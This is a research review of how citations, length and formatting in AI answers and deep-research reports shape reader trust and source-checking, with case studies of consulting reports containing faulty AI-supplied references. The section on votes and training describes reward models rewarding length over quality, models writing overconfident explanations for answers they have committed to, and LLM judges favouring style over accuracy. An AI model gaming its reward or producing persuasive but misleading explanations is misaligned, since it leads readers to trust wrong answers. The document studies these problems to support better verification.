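Citations could raise average trust and still reduce overreliance. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are correct and that a reader without sources accepts 60% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With sources, the reader accepts 75% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate rises from 60% to 69%, but the reader accepts 9 wrong answers instead of 12.

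*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined reliance on correct and incorrect answers separately and found that sources reduced overreliance on incorrect answers and increased appropriate reliance on correct ones. This is the strongest evidence against the view that citations simply make people gullible. But the benefit probably depends on the quality of the sources. The researchers presume that junk sources or broken links would not help, which is a reasonable expectation but not an experimental result.

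Li and Aral's experiment contains one example that points the other way. Two of the nine answers from Google were faulty, so the researchers left them out of the comparison between valid and invalid links. One, about government policies to fight inflation, included measures that fight deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about deflation. References still significantly raised trust in this answer. The other gave the recommended age range for a vaccine booster as 19 to 26, although the cited article gave a much wider range, and references did not significantly raise trust in it.

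Citations increased trust in the inflation answer even though it was wrong. But this was a single question, and references had a significant effect for only three of the nine questions. With so few faulty answers, the experiment can't show how often citations raise trust in wrong information.

### Why the results differ

Expertise probably explains part of the disagreement. Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree and among those who didn't work in technology. The researchers on SciArena may have known some of the cited papers well enough to recognize a bad citation without opening it. But the two voting sites also differed in their questions, sources and formatting, and the LLM judges used different categories for bad citations. To isolate the effect of expertise, a study would have to show the same answers to specialists and non-specialists.

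Access to the sources is a weaker explanation. Hou and colleagues point out that the people who judged the scientific answers could consult the cited papers. But participants in Li and Aral's experiment could also click on the references, and those in Ding and colleagues' experiment could at least see the web addresses. Access matters only if people use it and know enough to judge what they find.

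Whether people appear to prefer more citations depends on the statistical controls. On largely the same votes, Zhao and colleagues found a slight preference for more citations, while Hou and colleagues found a preference for fewer after controlling for diversity, content and the systems involved. Differences in controls can't explain why researchers penalized irrelevant citations and the general public didn't, because both results come from similar versions of the Bradley-Terry model. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the claims, so we don't know whether the researchers' preference for supporting citations would hold under their controls.

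What each study measured also matters. Someone rating a single answer has nothing to compare it with, while a voter who sees two answers side by side may notice that one cites a more suitable source. Readers of an AI research report are usually more like the rater, because they see only one report.

### From short answers to long reports

These answers are very different from a long report. On Search Arena, answers averaged 168 words for factual questions and 393 for requests for analysis, with about six citations each. In the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, a report from GPT-5's deep research agent had about 200 citations. SciArena's answers come closest to such a report because they draw together several papers, but Zhao and colleagues could not include OpenAI's and Google's deep research agents because of usage limits and the lack of a suitable programming interface.

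Five citations raised trust no more than one did, which suggests that the effect may level off early. If so, a report with 60 citations would gain little more trust from them than a report with five. But a long reference list might affect readers differently from a few bracketed numbers, for example if they take it as a sign that the agent has covered the whole subject. None of these studies compared reports that had few citations with reports that had many.

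People who read reports are also in a different situation from the participants in the two experiments, who earned about two dollars for rating a series of answers and had no decision to make based on them. A manager who has asked for a report may read it more carefully. But in Li and Aral's experiment, the extra attention that references attracted faded after three short answers, and a report takes much longer to read.

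It is also unclear whether researchers or the general public better represent the people who read these reports. The results for researchers are encouraging, but they come from trained people judging scientific answers. Many people ask for a report because they don't know the subject, which makes them more like the general public in these studies. A chemist who asks for a report on employment law may be no better than anyone else at noticing that a cited case doesn't support the claim.

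## Do length and polished structure raise trust?

People are more confident in an AI answer when it comes with a longer explanation, even if the answer is no more likely to be correct. Longer answers also tend to win preference votes, while headings, lists and bold type matter much less. The evidence comes from explanations of about 10 to 115 words and from chat answers, not from long AI research reports.

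### Longer explanations for the same answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. In the part that tested length, 179 people each judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. They saw the model's explanation but no sources.

The researchers had the models write nine kinds of explanation, combining three lengths with three degrees of certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a degree of certainty, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers told the models whether to write "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. Each participant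 saw a question with only one kind of explanation. The answer was the same in every version, so a longer explanation could not make it more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and more confident still when the explanations were long. They measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. The factor was above 100 for short explanations against bare answers and 25 for long explanations against short ones, and the researchers count anything above 10 as strong. Participants were less confident when the model wrote that it was not sure.

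The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, readers were more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, where chance is 50%. The Bayes factor favoured no difference between the two. Both figures are probably low partly because the statements of certainty were often misleading. Another 122 people, who saw the models' ordinary explanations, scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities gave 75% to 78% on the same measure.

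This is better evidence of overreliance than most of the citation experiments provide, because the researchers knew which answers were correct. People who read the ordinary explanations already overestimated the models' accuracy, so longer explanations would tend to make their calibration worse. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose the model's answer 82% of the time, although it was right only about half the time. They had little reason to choose differently, because when they overruled the model, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%.

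Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. But the longer explanations often contained more reasons too, and a reader who can't check those reasons may still find them convincing. The experiment can't separate the effect of more words from the effect of more apparent reasons. An effect of apparent reasons would fit *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

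### Who is swayed by quantity?

In 1984, psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo studied a similar question by comparing messages containing three arguments with messages containing nine. Readers with little personal stake in the issue agreed more with the nine-argument messages. For readers with a stake, the effect of adding arguments depended on the arguments' quality.

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, varied the length of the arguments instead of their number. They had 120 psychology students read an interview in which a biology student argued against environmental protection. Both versions of the interview contained three arguments, which averaged about 160 words each in one version and 80 in the other. Readers in a pretest had rated the two versions as similar in strength. The researchers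 had also asked the students to list facts they knew about environmental protection and things they had done about it.

When the arguments were long, the 39 students who listed the least knowledge moved about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale towards the speaker's view. Length had almost no effect on the other students. The long version also made the speaker seem more expert, although readers did not rate its arguments as more valid. This fits the hypothesis that people take length as a sign of care or competence. But the test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not significant overall, so the difference between the groups is uncertain.

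A later experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, also compared nine arguments with three but found no significant effect of quantity, whether or not readers had a stake in the issue. The suggested reason is that the study involved a vote on students' own exam questions, which may have made everyone read carefully.

People who ask for an AI research report usually have a stake in the subject but may know little about it. Petty and Cacioppo's result suggests that these readers will look for good arguments, while Wood and colleagues' result suggests that length will sway them. Both could be true, since readers who want to judge the arguments but lack the knowledge to do so may judge by appearance instead. None of these experiments varied both stake and knowledge, and all of them measured agreement with an opinion rather than belief in facts.

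### Longer answers win more votes

Preference votes provide much more data. The table uses the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, with length as the added feature. The last column shows how often the longer answer would win between two equally strong systems whose answers differed by one standard unit of length. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots.

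| Votes | Length coefficient | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, all questions (Miroyan and colleagues) | 0.334 | 58% |
| Search Arena, factual questions only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Chatbot Arena (Chen and colleagues) | 0.238 | 56% |
| SciArena, researchers only (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.141 | 54% |

Researchers on SciArena seem to favor longer answers less than the general public does, and their small preference disappears under stricter controls. When Hou and colleagues controlled for citations and the amount of content unique to each answer, longer answers were 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, which was not a significant difference. Unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points. Researchers may therefore have liked longer answers for the content they added.

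The same analysis gives a very different result for ResearchQA, where an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points (95% confidence interval 13.9 to 29.0). All 169 comparisons were between the same two models, and the analysis did not control for which model wrote which answer. If one model tended to write answers that were both longer and better, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of that model's other strengths. The much larger SciArena analysis controls for the model, so it is the better guide to what researchers want.

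As with citations, these votes don't show that people trusted the longer answers more. Voters may have wanted the extra coverage, which would help explain why length matters only half as much for factual questions on Search Arena, where coverage is less useful. Voters also reward qualities that few people would take as signs of accuracy. On Chatbot Arena, for example, very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

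The extra length is sometimes useful. Zhao and colleagues had four researchers spend an hour with each of several tools, including OpenAI's and Google's deep research agents. For exploratory questions, the agents' longer reports sometimes contained more useful information than SciArena's answers. Few other observations concern long reports, but this one comes from four people and doesn't show whether they trusted the reports too much.

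In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved language models' judgments but made no significant difference for crowd workers. Perhaps the separate score didn't help the crowd workers because they hadn't noticed the errors.

### Headings, lists and bold type

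Formatting has a much smaller effect than length in these votes. Chen and colleagues estimated coefficients of 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type, against 0.238 for length. If two systems were equally strong, a difference of one standard unit in headings would raise the chance of winning for the one with more headings from 50% to less than 51%.

These figures come from a method for separating style from substance in the Chatbot Arena rankings, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They measure length as a relative difference:

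(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

The length measure is the difference between two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. Adding length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model corrects the chatbot ranking for style, so that it reflects strength alone.

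When the website introduced the correction in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking that corrects for length and formatting, and also for loading time. But such corrections can remove some of the credit a chatbot deserves if its answers are longer because it explains its reasoning and the explanations make the answers better.

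The small coefficients reflect only the formatting differences that occurred on one website, where both answers often had similar formatting, and they don't cover tables, so they don't prove that formatting is unimportant. SciArena doesn't measure the effect of formatting, because Zhao and colleagues removed the formatting before researchers voted. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models (models trained to score answers) strongly prefer lists, links, bold text and emojis.

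None of these studies gave readers the same research report at different lengths or in different formats. The effect of length might level off long before a report reaches thirty pages, or reverse if readers lose patience. Headings may also work differently in a long document, where they make it look professional but also help readers find and check claims. An experiment could give people short and long versions of a report with the same correct and incorrect claims, then measure how many of each kind they accept.

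### LLM judges and long answers

Language models that judge answers often prefer longer ones more strongly than people do. Hou and colleagues tested four such judges on SciArena's questions, where people had no significant preference for length. Three of the judges were 9 to 11 points more likely to choose an answer when it was one standard deviation longer. The same three also favoured longer answers on ResearchQA, by 6 to 11 points. Telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of their decisions.

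The exception was Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to judge answers. It showed almost no preference for length on SciArena, so the bias is not inevitable. Length is only part of the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with direct measures of a model's knowledge.

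### How votes could make reports longer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train language models on people's choices between answers. Developers first train a reward model to predict those choices and score each answer. They then adjust the language model to write answers that score higher. If people choose longer answers more often, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length, and the language model can then learn to write longer answers.

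Suppose a reward model has learned exactly the preference for length found on Search Arena, so it adds 0.334 to an answer's score for each standard unit of extra length. An answer that is one unit longer than another but scores 0.2 lower on everything else combined would then score 0.134 higher overall. The reward model would predict that the longer answer wins 53% of the time, so training would push the language model towards the worse answer.

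Rankings could have a similar effect without any training on votes. A company with two versions of a model may release the one that ranks higher, and if the ranking doesn't correct for length, the higher-ranked version may be the one that writes more.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Votes from the general public and most of the LLM judges favour length, but votes from researchers may not. *From Lists to Emojis* shows that biasing less than 1% of the data was enough to produce a significant preference for a format. Skywork suggests that developers can avoid such a bias. A Manning textbook on the training method says that answers from models trained this way have grown longer and are heavily formatted, which it calls "chattiness". This trend matches the prediction but doesn't show that the votes caused it.

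Steyvers and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the same kind of training could make explanations too convincing. They also propose that once a model commits to an answer, it then writes whatever text makes that answer seem likely. This would produce overconfident explanations even if nobody had voted for them.

Extending these findings from chat answers to research reports is an inference, because none of these studies measured the length of an agent's reports before and after training on votes. A simpler explanation for long reports is that companies sell deep research agents as a way to get a full report instead of a quick answer, and can instruct the agents to write one. Reports could then be long even if voters had no preference for length.

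## How often do readers check the sources?

Readers seldom open the cited sources. In logs from one tool that writes long, cited reports, people opened a cited paper from about 4% to 6% of reports. Experiments with short AI answers found higher rates. People who saw an AI summary in Google's search results clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits. These low rates don't prove overreliance, because readers may check a claim another way or not need to check it.

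### Readers of full reports

The best evidence on long reports comes from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools searches academic papers and writes a report in sections, with citations in the text. The reports run from 1,500 to 4,000 words, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of more than 250,000 queries to this tool and a companion tool that lists papers, made between February and August 2025.

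Users opened the page of at least one cited paper from 5.5% of the reports that an LLM judge rated high in quality and 3.8% of those it rated low. The link leads to the paper's entry in an academic search engine, so these users still had to find the passage behind the claim.

The two percentages don't include a quicker check, clicking on a citation in the text to open a card with excerpts from the paper. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% between users' first and fourth queries. Haddad and colleagues conclude that users learn to verify claims as they gain experience. But the rate could also have risen because people who like to look at evidence are more likely to keep using the tool.

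Many users don't read the whole report either. Each section shows only a one-sentence summary until the reader expands it, and users skipped the introduction in 43% of reports. The median session lasted 8 minutes, including the roughly 2 minutes the tool takes to write a report. If checking a source takes three minutes, the remaining 6 minutes are enough to check two sources, with no time left to read the report. Half of the users later returned to an earlier report, so they may see the same unchecked error more than once.

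### Short answers, search results and Wikipedia

The other measurements come from shorter AI texts and from Wikipedia. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, described earlier, people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates put set questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, to nine AI systems and judged the accuracy of the answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Four of the eight answers came with three clickable sources each.

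Two studies recorded ordinary browsing. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues tracked 900 US adults during March 2025 to see what they did after Google showed them an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the search results (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged four weeks of reading on English Wikipedia in 2019, which gives a baseline for text written by people (*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, 2020).

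| Study | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation, which showed its web address | 9.8% of cited answers (193 of 1,976) |
| Ouyang and Narechania, ChatGPT only | Hovering over a reference | About 22% |
| Ouyang and Narechania, ChatGPT only | Clicking on a reference | About 12% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Clicking on at least one source | 25.8% of answers with sources (318 of 1,232) |
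| Chapekis and colleagues | Going next to one of the first three sources cited in the AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Clicking on at least one link in the reference list | 0.29% of page views |

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of participants who were given citations hovered over at least one. Those who saw five citations did so more often than those who saw one, perhaps only because there were more to hover over. Hovering is weak evidence that someone checked a source, since people can move the mouse over a citation by accident, and seeing a web address doesn't tell them whether the page supports the claim.

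In a study of 12 students by Ouyang and Narechania, hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on all nine systems. The students had been asked to judge accuracy, so they had more reason than most readers to open the references. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates, but 12 students are too few to compare the systems, and the researchers call the study preliminary.

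The Google figure is probably too low. It excludes clicks on a fourth or later source, and the researchers collected the search pages in April, when some AI Overviews may have cited different sources from the ones people saw in March. Even a rate several times higher would be low, though many of these searches were probably for simple facts that few people would bother to verify.

The Wikipedia figure shows that people rarely follow references in human-written text either. The click rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones. Piccardi and colleagues also compared articles matched on topic, popularity and number of citations, and found a lower rate for long articles (0.27%) than for short ones (0.68%). Articles that grew between October 2018 and April 2019 also received fewer clicks per view. If AI research reports follow the same pattern, readers would check the longest reports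 least relative to their length.

Readers sometimes click a citation for reasons other than doubting a claim. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that people follow references when an article lacks the information they want, which would explain why short and low-quality articles get more clicks. On Asta, the better reports got more clicks, probably because they cited papers that users wanted to read. Counting every click as a check therefore overstates how often people verify claims.

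People also check more when someone is watching. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a source-clicking rate of 63.8% in a separate study where participants spoke their thoughts aloud, compared with 25.8% where they did not. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), participants asked to examine a cited AI answer opened a median of only two source papers with an ordinary interface. Some questioned a chatbot about the papers instead of reading them.

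Individual readers also differ widely from the average. In the experiment with 308 adults, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked in all four tasks where they could. Those 45 people, 15% of the sample, accounted for 57% of the answers with a click.

### Do few clicks mean overreliance?

A reader who ignores the citations may already know the subject, have little at stake or check the claim elsewhere. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded every page that 199 people visited while answering six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. For all six questions, 82 people visited websites other than AI tools, while 63 never did. Only 1% of those visits came from links supplied by the chatbot, so a log of clicks on its citations would have missed nearly all the checking.

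That experiment made checking unusually easy, because a button beside the chatbot opened a Google search for the question. Participants also knew that software was recording their visits. The share of people who check elsewhere is probably lower in ordinary use, but nobody has measured it for readers of long reports.

Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers search and summarize literature with AI. All of them used shortcuts to judge papers, such as whether they knew the authors, how often the paper was cited or where it was published. Ten kept AI to low-stakes tasks, and eight repeatedly checked details such as names, years and citations by hand. A familiar author makes a paper more likely to be sound, but doesn't show that it supports the claim it is cited for.

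Some reasons for not checking are less reassuring. In *VArify* (2026), a study of AI answers about food science, one participant didn't check answers that matched their expectations, and another accepted answers that "looked generic enough". Participants tended to start from the answer and look for evidence that agreed with it, and some stopped checking after a few entries in a table. These observations of individuals don't show how common each habit is. A reader who checks only surprising claims will miss errors that sound plausible.

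In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants clicked on sources about as often when the AI's answer was wrong (25%) as when it was correct (27%). When the AI was wrong, 37% of those who clicked gave the right answer, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Not clicking was therefore linked to overreliance, although more careful people may both click more and answer better. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the error rates would be lower in everyday use.

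Checking elsewhere doesn't guarantee a better answer. Yazan and colleagues also found that people were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a correct one. In their study, the number of ordinary websites people visited didn't predict accuracy, but consulting other AI tools did. This may be because the researchers chose questions for which search results were confusing or contradictory.

### Why do people who check trust less?

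Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. People may be more likely to check answers they already doubt, which is how the researchers interpret the result, or they may lose trust after seeing a poor source, or both. Yazan and colleagues found that people with less trust in chatbots were more likely to visit other sources, but the researchers measured trust after the task, when checking could already have changed it.

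In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who clicked on a source rated the justification for an answer lower than people who didn't, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale when the answer was correct and 0.79 points when it was wrong. This suggests that doubt isn't the whole explanation, because if doubters simply clicked more and rated everything lower, the two gaps should be about the same. The larger gap for wrong answers is what one would expect if reading the sources exposed the errors. But people who click may also be better at noticing a weak answer before they open anything. An experiment could settle the question by telling randomly chosen people to open the sources.

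If doubt prompts readers to check sources, those who trust a report too much are the least likely to discover its errors.

### How much can a spot check show?

Checking every source is often impractical. At three minutes a source, the roughly 200 citations in a report from GPT-5's deep research agent would take ten hours. A spot check is cheaper because the reader opens only a sample of the cited sources and compares them with the claims. If a share *p* of the claims is unsupported and the reader checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one unsupported claim is

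P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a quarter of a report's claims are unsupported, a reader who checks five randomly chosen claims has a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of finding at least one of them. If one claim in twenty is unsupported, the chance is only 23%.

A clean result also leaves room for many errors. To find out how many, suppose all *n* checks pass and look for the highest error rate at which this would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

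p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten clean checks this is 26%, so at 95% confidence the reader can rule out only error rates above about a quarter.

| Random checks | Time | Chance of finding an error if 25% of claims are unsupported | Chance if 5% are unsupported | Highest error rate not ruled out if all checks pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 minutes | 76% | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 94% | 40% | 26% |
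| 20 | 1 hour | over 99% | 64% | 14% |

A spot check can expose a bad report more easily than it can prove that a report is good. One unsupported claim in five checks is compatible with an error rate anywhere from below 1% to about 72%, so a reader who finds one should check more claims before deciding whether to discard the report.

The formulas treat each check as an independent draw from a very large report. In a report with exactly 60 citations, ten clean checks set a slightly lower limit of 14 unsupported claims, or 23%. Readers' mistakes are a bigger problem. If a quarter of a report's claims are unsupported and a reader notices only 60% of the unsupported claims they check, the chance of catching at least one in five checks falls from 76% to 56%.

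The sample also has to be random. Wikipedia readers are more likely to click on references near the top or bottom of a page, and a reader who does the same with a report learns little about the citations in the middle. Numbering the citations and choosing which to check with a random number generator avoids this.

### When to check the claims that matter most

Readers can estimate how reliable a whole report is by checking a random sample of its citations. This is useful when they plan to use many parts of the report, pass it on to colleagues with different needs, or decide whether to use the same agent again. It is a poor safeguard for a decision that depends on only a few claims.

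In the earlier example, a manager's decision to enter a market depends on five claims. If the report has 60 claims with one citation each, a random sample of five would miss all five important claims 64% of the time. Checking those five directly takes the same 15 minutes. The result is weak evidence about the other 55 claims, because the important ones may be harder or easier to support, but the decision doesn't depend on the others.

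Checking a source is worthwhile, roughly, when the check costs less than the expected loss from skipping it. If the reader's time is worth $60 an hour, a three-minute check costs $3. If there is a one-in-four chance that the claim is unsupported, and the check would reveal this, it is worthwhile when relying on an unsupported claim would cost more than $12 on average. Few background details in a report could cost the reader that much, but a market size or licence fee used to justify a large investment easily could.

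Important claims also need more than a check that the source supports them, since the source itself may be wrong. For the licence fee, the manager could look up the regulator's current price list even if the report cites a news article that gives the same figure. An important claim may also have no citation, so a random sample of citations would miss it.

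## Do organisations catch the errors before they publish?

Organisations do not reliably catch the errors before they publish. Since 2025, outsiders have found faulty references in reports by all of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). It is not known how many errors such firms catch before publication, because those errors never become public. The cases show how long, cited reports with faulty references get through review, but they can't be used to judge any deep research agent because it is rarely clear which AI tool the writers used.

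### Deloitte's health workforce plan

In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page plan by Deloitte to address its shortage of nurses and doctors. The plan cost nearly C$1.6 million and was supposed to guide ten years of hiring. Six months later, the local news outlet The Independent found that it cited at least four papers that did not seem to exist (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.*).

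The outlet contacted researchers named in the references. Deloitte had cited a study of a retention programme for rural nurses as evidence that financial incentives save money in the long run. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor listed as a co-author, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, listed as an author of a paper on local recruitment, said the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named. Both women had done research in the field, so a reviewer who looked only for familiar names would have been reassured.

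A third reference was cited for the claim that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workload and stress. It linked to a real article on the named journal's website, but that article was about something else, and the journal's owner later confirmed that it had never published the cited paper. The claim is uncontroversial and may well be true, but the reference doesn't support it.

Deloitte replied that AI "was not used to write the report" but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The firm accepted full responsibility for the accuracy of its citations and promised corrections, which it said would not affect the findings. If this account is right, the process resembled the post-rationalization described earlier, except that people wrote the claims and AI supplied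 some of the references.

Deleting an invented study leaves the claim about savings unsupported. Deloitte's recommendations could still be valid if they rest on other evidence, but the firm would have to name that evidence to show that the findings are sound.

The province had already been warned in September 2025, when Radio-Canada, as CTV News noted, reported at least 15 references to non-existent sources in another major government report, on education. Deloitte's plan was still on the government's website in November, with no mention of AI. When the story broke, the firm did not answer questions about a refund. It later submitted an amended version, according to AB magazine, which is published by the accountants' body ACCA.

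### KPMG's report on agentic AI

KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* on 28 October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026). The report presented the firm's annual study of customer experience, with examples of organisations that use AI agents. GPTZero, which sells software that detects AI-written text and faulty citations, published an audit of the report's 45 references on 12 June 2026, more than seven months after the report came out.

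In the KPMG instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero judged five of the 45 references it checked to be accurate. Another 28 had a wrong title, author or date but resembled a real source, and 12 were too vague to match with confidence. GPTZero classed 16 of those 28 as hallucinations. It uses that term more broadly than "fabricated citation", since each of the 16 has a likely match among real sources. The audit doesn't prove that any of the 45 sources was invented outright.

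Consulting firms often shorten their references, and a person might paraphrase a title, but GPTZero argues that a person would not paraphrase titles throughout a list or repeatedly name an article's subject as its author. Four of the five accurate references are in a group of nine that is formatted differently from the rest, which suggests that someone edited that group or used a better tool for it.

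GPTZero also compared 33 of the references with the claims they were cited to support, using the most likely source for each reference. The table combines its two sets of verdicts.

| Verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong details, verdict unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |
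| Total (33) | 12 | 7 | 14 |

A badly written reference is a poor guide to whether its source supports the claim. Six of the 16 "hallucinations" led to a source that fully supported the claim, while two of the five accurate references led to one that did not fully support it. GPTZero may have caused some of the failures by matching a reference to the wrong page.

Other errors in KPMG's report are hard to explain away. KPMG wrote that the East Japan Railway Company used AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. The source it cited for the Dutch telecom company KPN uses "agents" to mean human staff. KPMG also claimed that the National Health Service in Greater Manchester used AI agents to triage patients and predict readmissions. Futurism's *Insulting Firm* traces this claim to a press release about a tool for detecting lung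 cancer. The NHS, the bank UBS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had misdescribed their use of AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

Checking three references at random would probably have exposed the problem. With 40 of the 45 references faulty, the chance that all three would be accurate is below 0.1%. A reviewer who ignored wrong titles and only compared claims with sources would still have had an 82% chance of finding an unsupported claim by checking three of the 33 traceable references. This fits GPTZero's suspicion that nobody at KPMG checked the references, though KPMG hasn't confirmed it.

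KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how it came to publish it. In a statement quoted in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, the firm added that it expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". If those guidelines already applied in October 2025, the firm had a suitable rule and failed to enforce it.

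By then, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered KPMG's report, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT and Gemini were citing it. A deep research agent that found the report's claims could repeat them and correctly cite KPMG as the source.

### Other published reports

The table summarizes these two cases and four others.

| Document | Purpose | Faulty references | Found by | Time after publication | Outcome |
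|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Canada | Plan health-care hiring | At least 4 | News outlet | 6 months | Amended |
| KPMG | Present research on customer experience | 40 of 45 | GPTZero | 7 months | Withdrawn |
| Deloitte, Australia | Review a welfare compliance system | Several | Researcher | 1 to 2 months | Amended, partial refund |
| EY Canada | Analyse fraud in loyalty programmes | 16 of 27, and 4 doubtful | GPTZero | At least 4 months | Withdrawn |
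| PwC Middle East, four reports | Win consulting work | 4 fake, others flawed | GPTZero | Up to 21 months | Some citations updated |
| Accenture and a Spanish university | Assess AI's potential in African farming | 15 | GPTZero | — | Correction promised |

Deloitte's report for the Australian government ran to 237 pages and cost about US$290,000, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). The report cited papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A researcher became suspicious because it credited a Sydney law professor with a book whose title was far outside her field (Fortune, 2025). Deloitte's revised version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. The firm said the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations.

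EY Canada's report is a clearer case of invented sources than KPMG's. Raconteur reports that 16 of its 27 references cited sources that don't exist. The report also contradicted itself, according to AB magazine, and a careful reader could have caught this without checking any sources. Its summary valued all loyalty points at over US$200 billion, with 30% to 50% of them unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at over US$200 billion.

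PwC's reports had few fake references but many unsupported claims. The PwC instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* identified only four references that met GPTZero's definition of fake. But in one report, PwC claimed that four governments were using "Citizen Pulse", which it presented as its own system for analysing public feedback, and none of the cited pages supported the claim. Another report said China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the source it cited put the number at 3.58 million. The 13 million figure matches the number of electric cars sold there since 2010. GPTZero picked out a handful of claims from each report, so its findings don't give an error rate.

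One web address in a PwC report ended with a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. The tag is a rare clue to which tool was used, but it doesn't show whether someone used ChatGPT's research agent or an ordinary chat. International Accounting Bulletin reported that the *Financial Times* verified GPTZero's findings. The Decoder reported that PwC told the newspaper it takes accuracy seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". New citations would not correct any false claims in the report.

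Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reports up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies in Accenture's research. *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (中新经纬, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* story, says some of the 15 faulty citations had wrong titles or authors' names, mistakes that can occur in references to real works. A co-founder of GPTZero said most of the errors fitted the pattern of AI inventions. Accenture said there was no evidence that AI had caused them, but later promised a correction.

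Governments have also been embarrassed by AI fabrications in their own documents. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) covers five cases, including South Africa's AI policy document.

### Do authors and reviewers check references?

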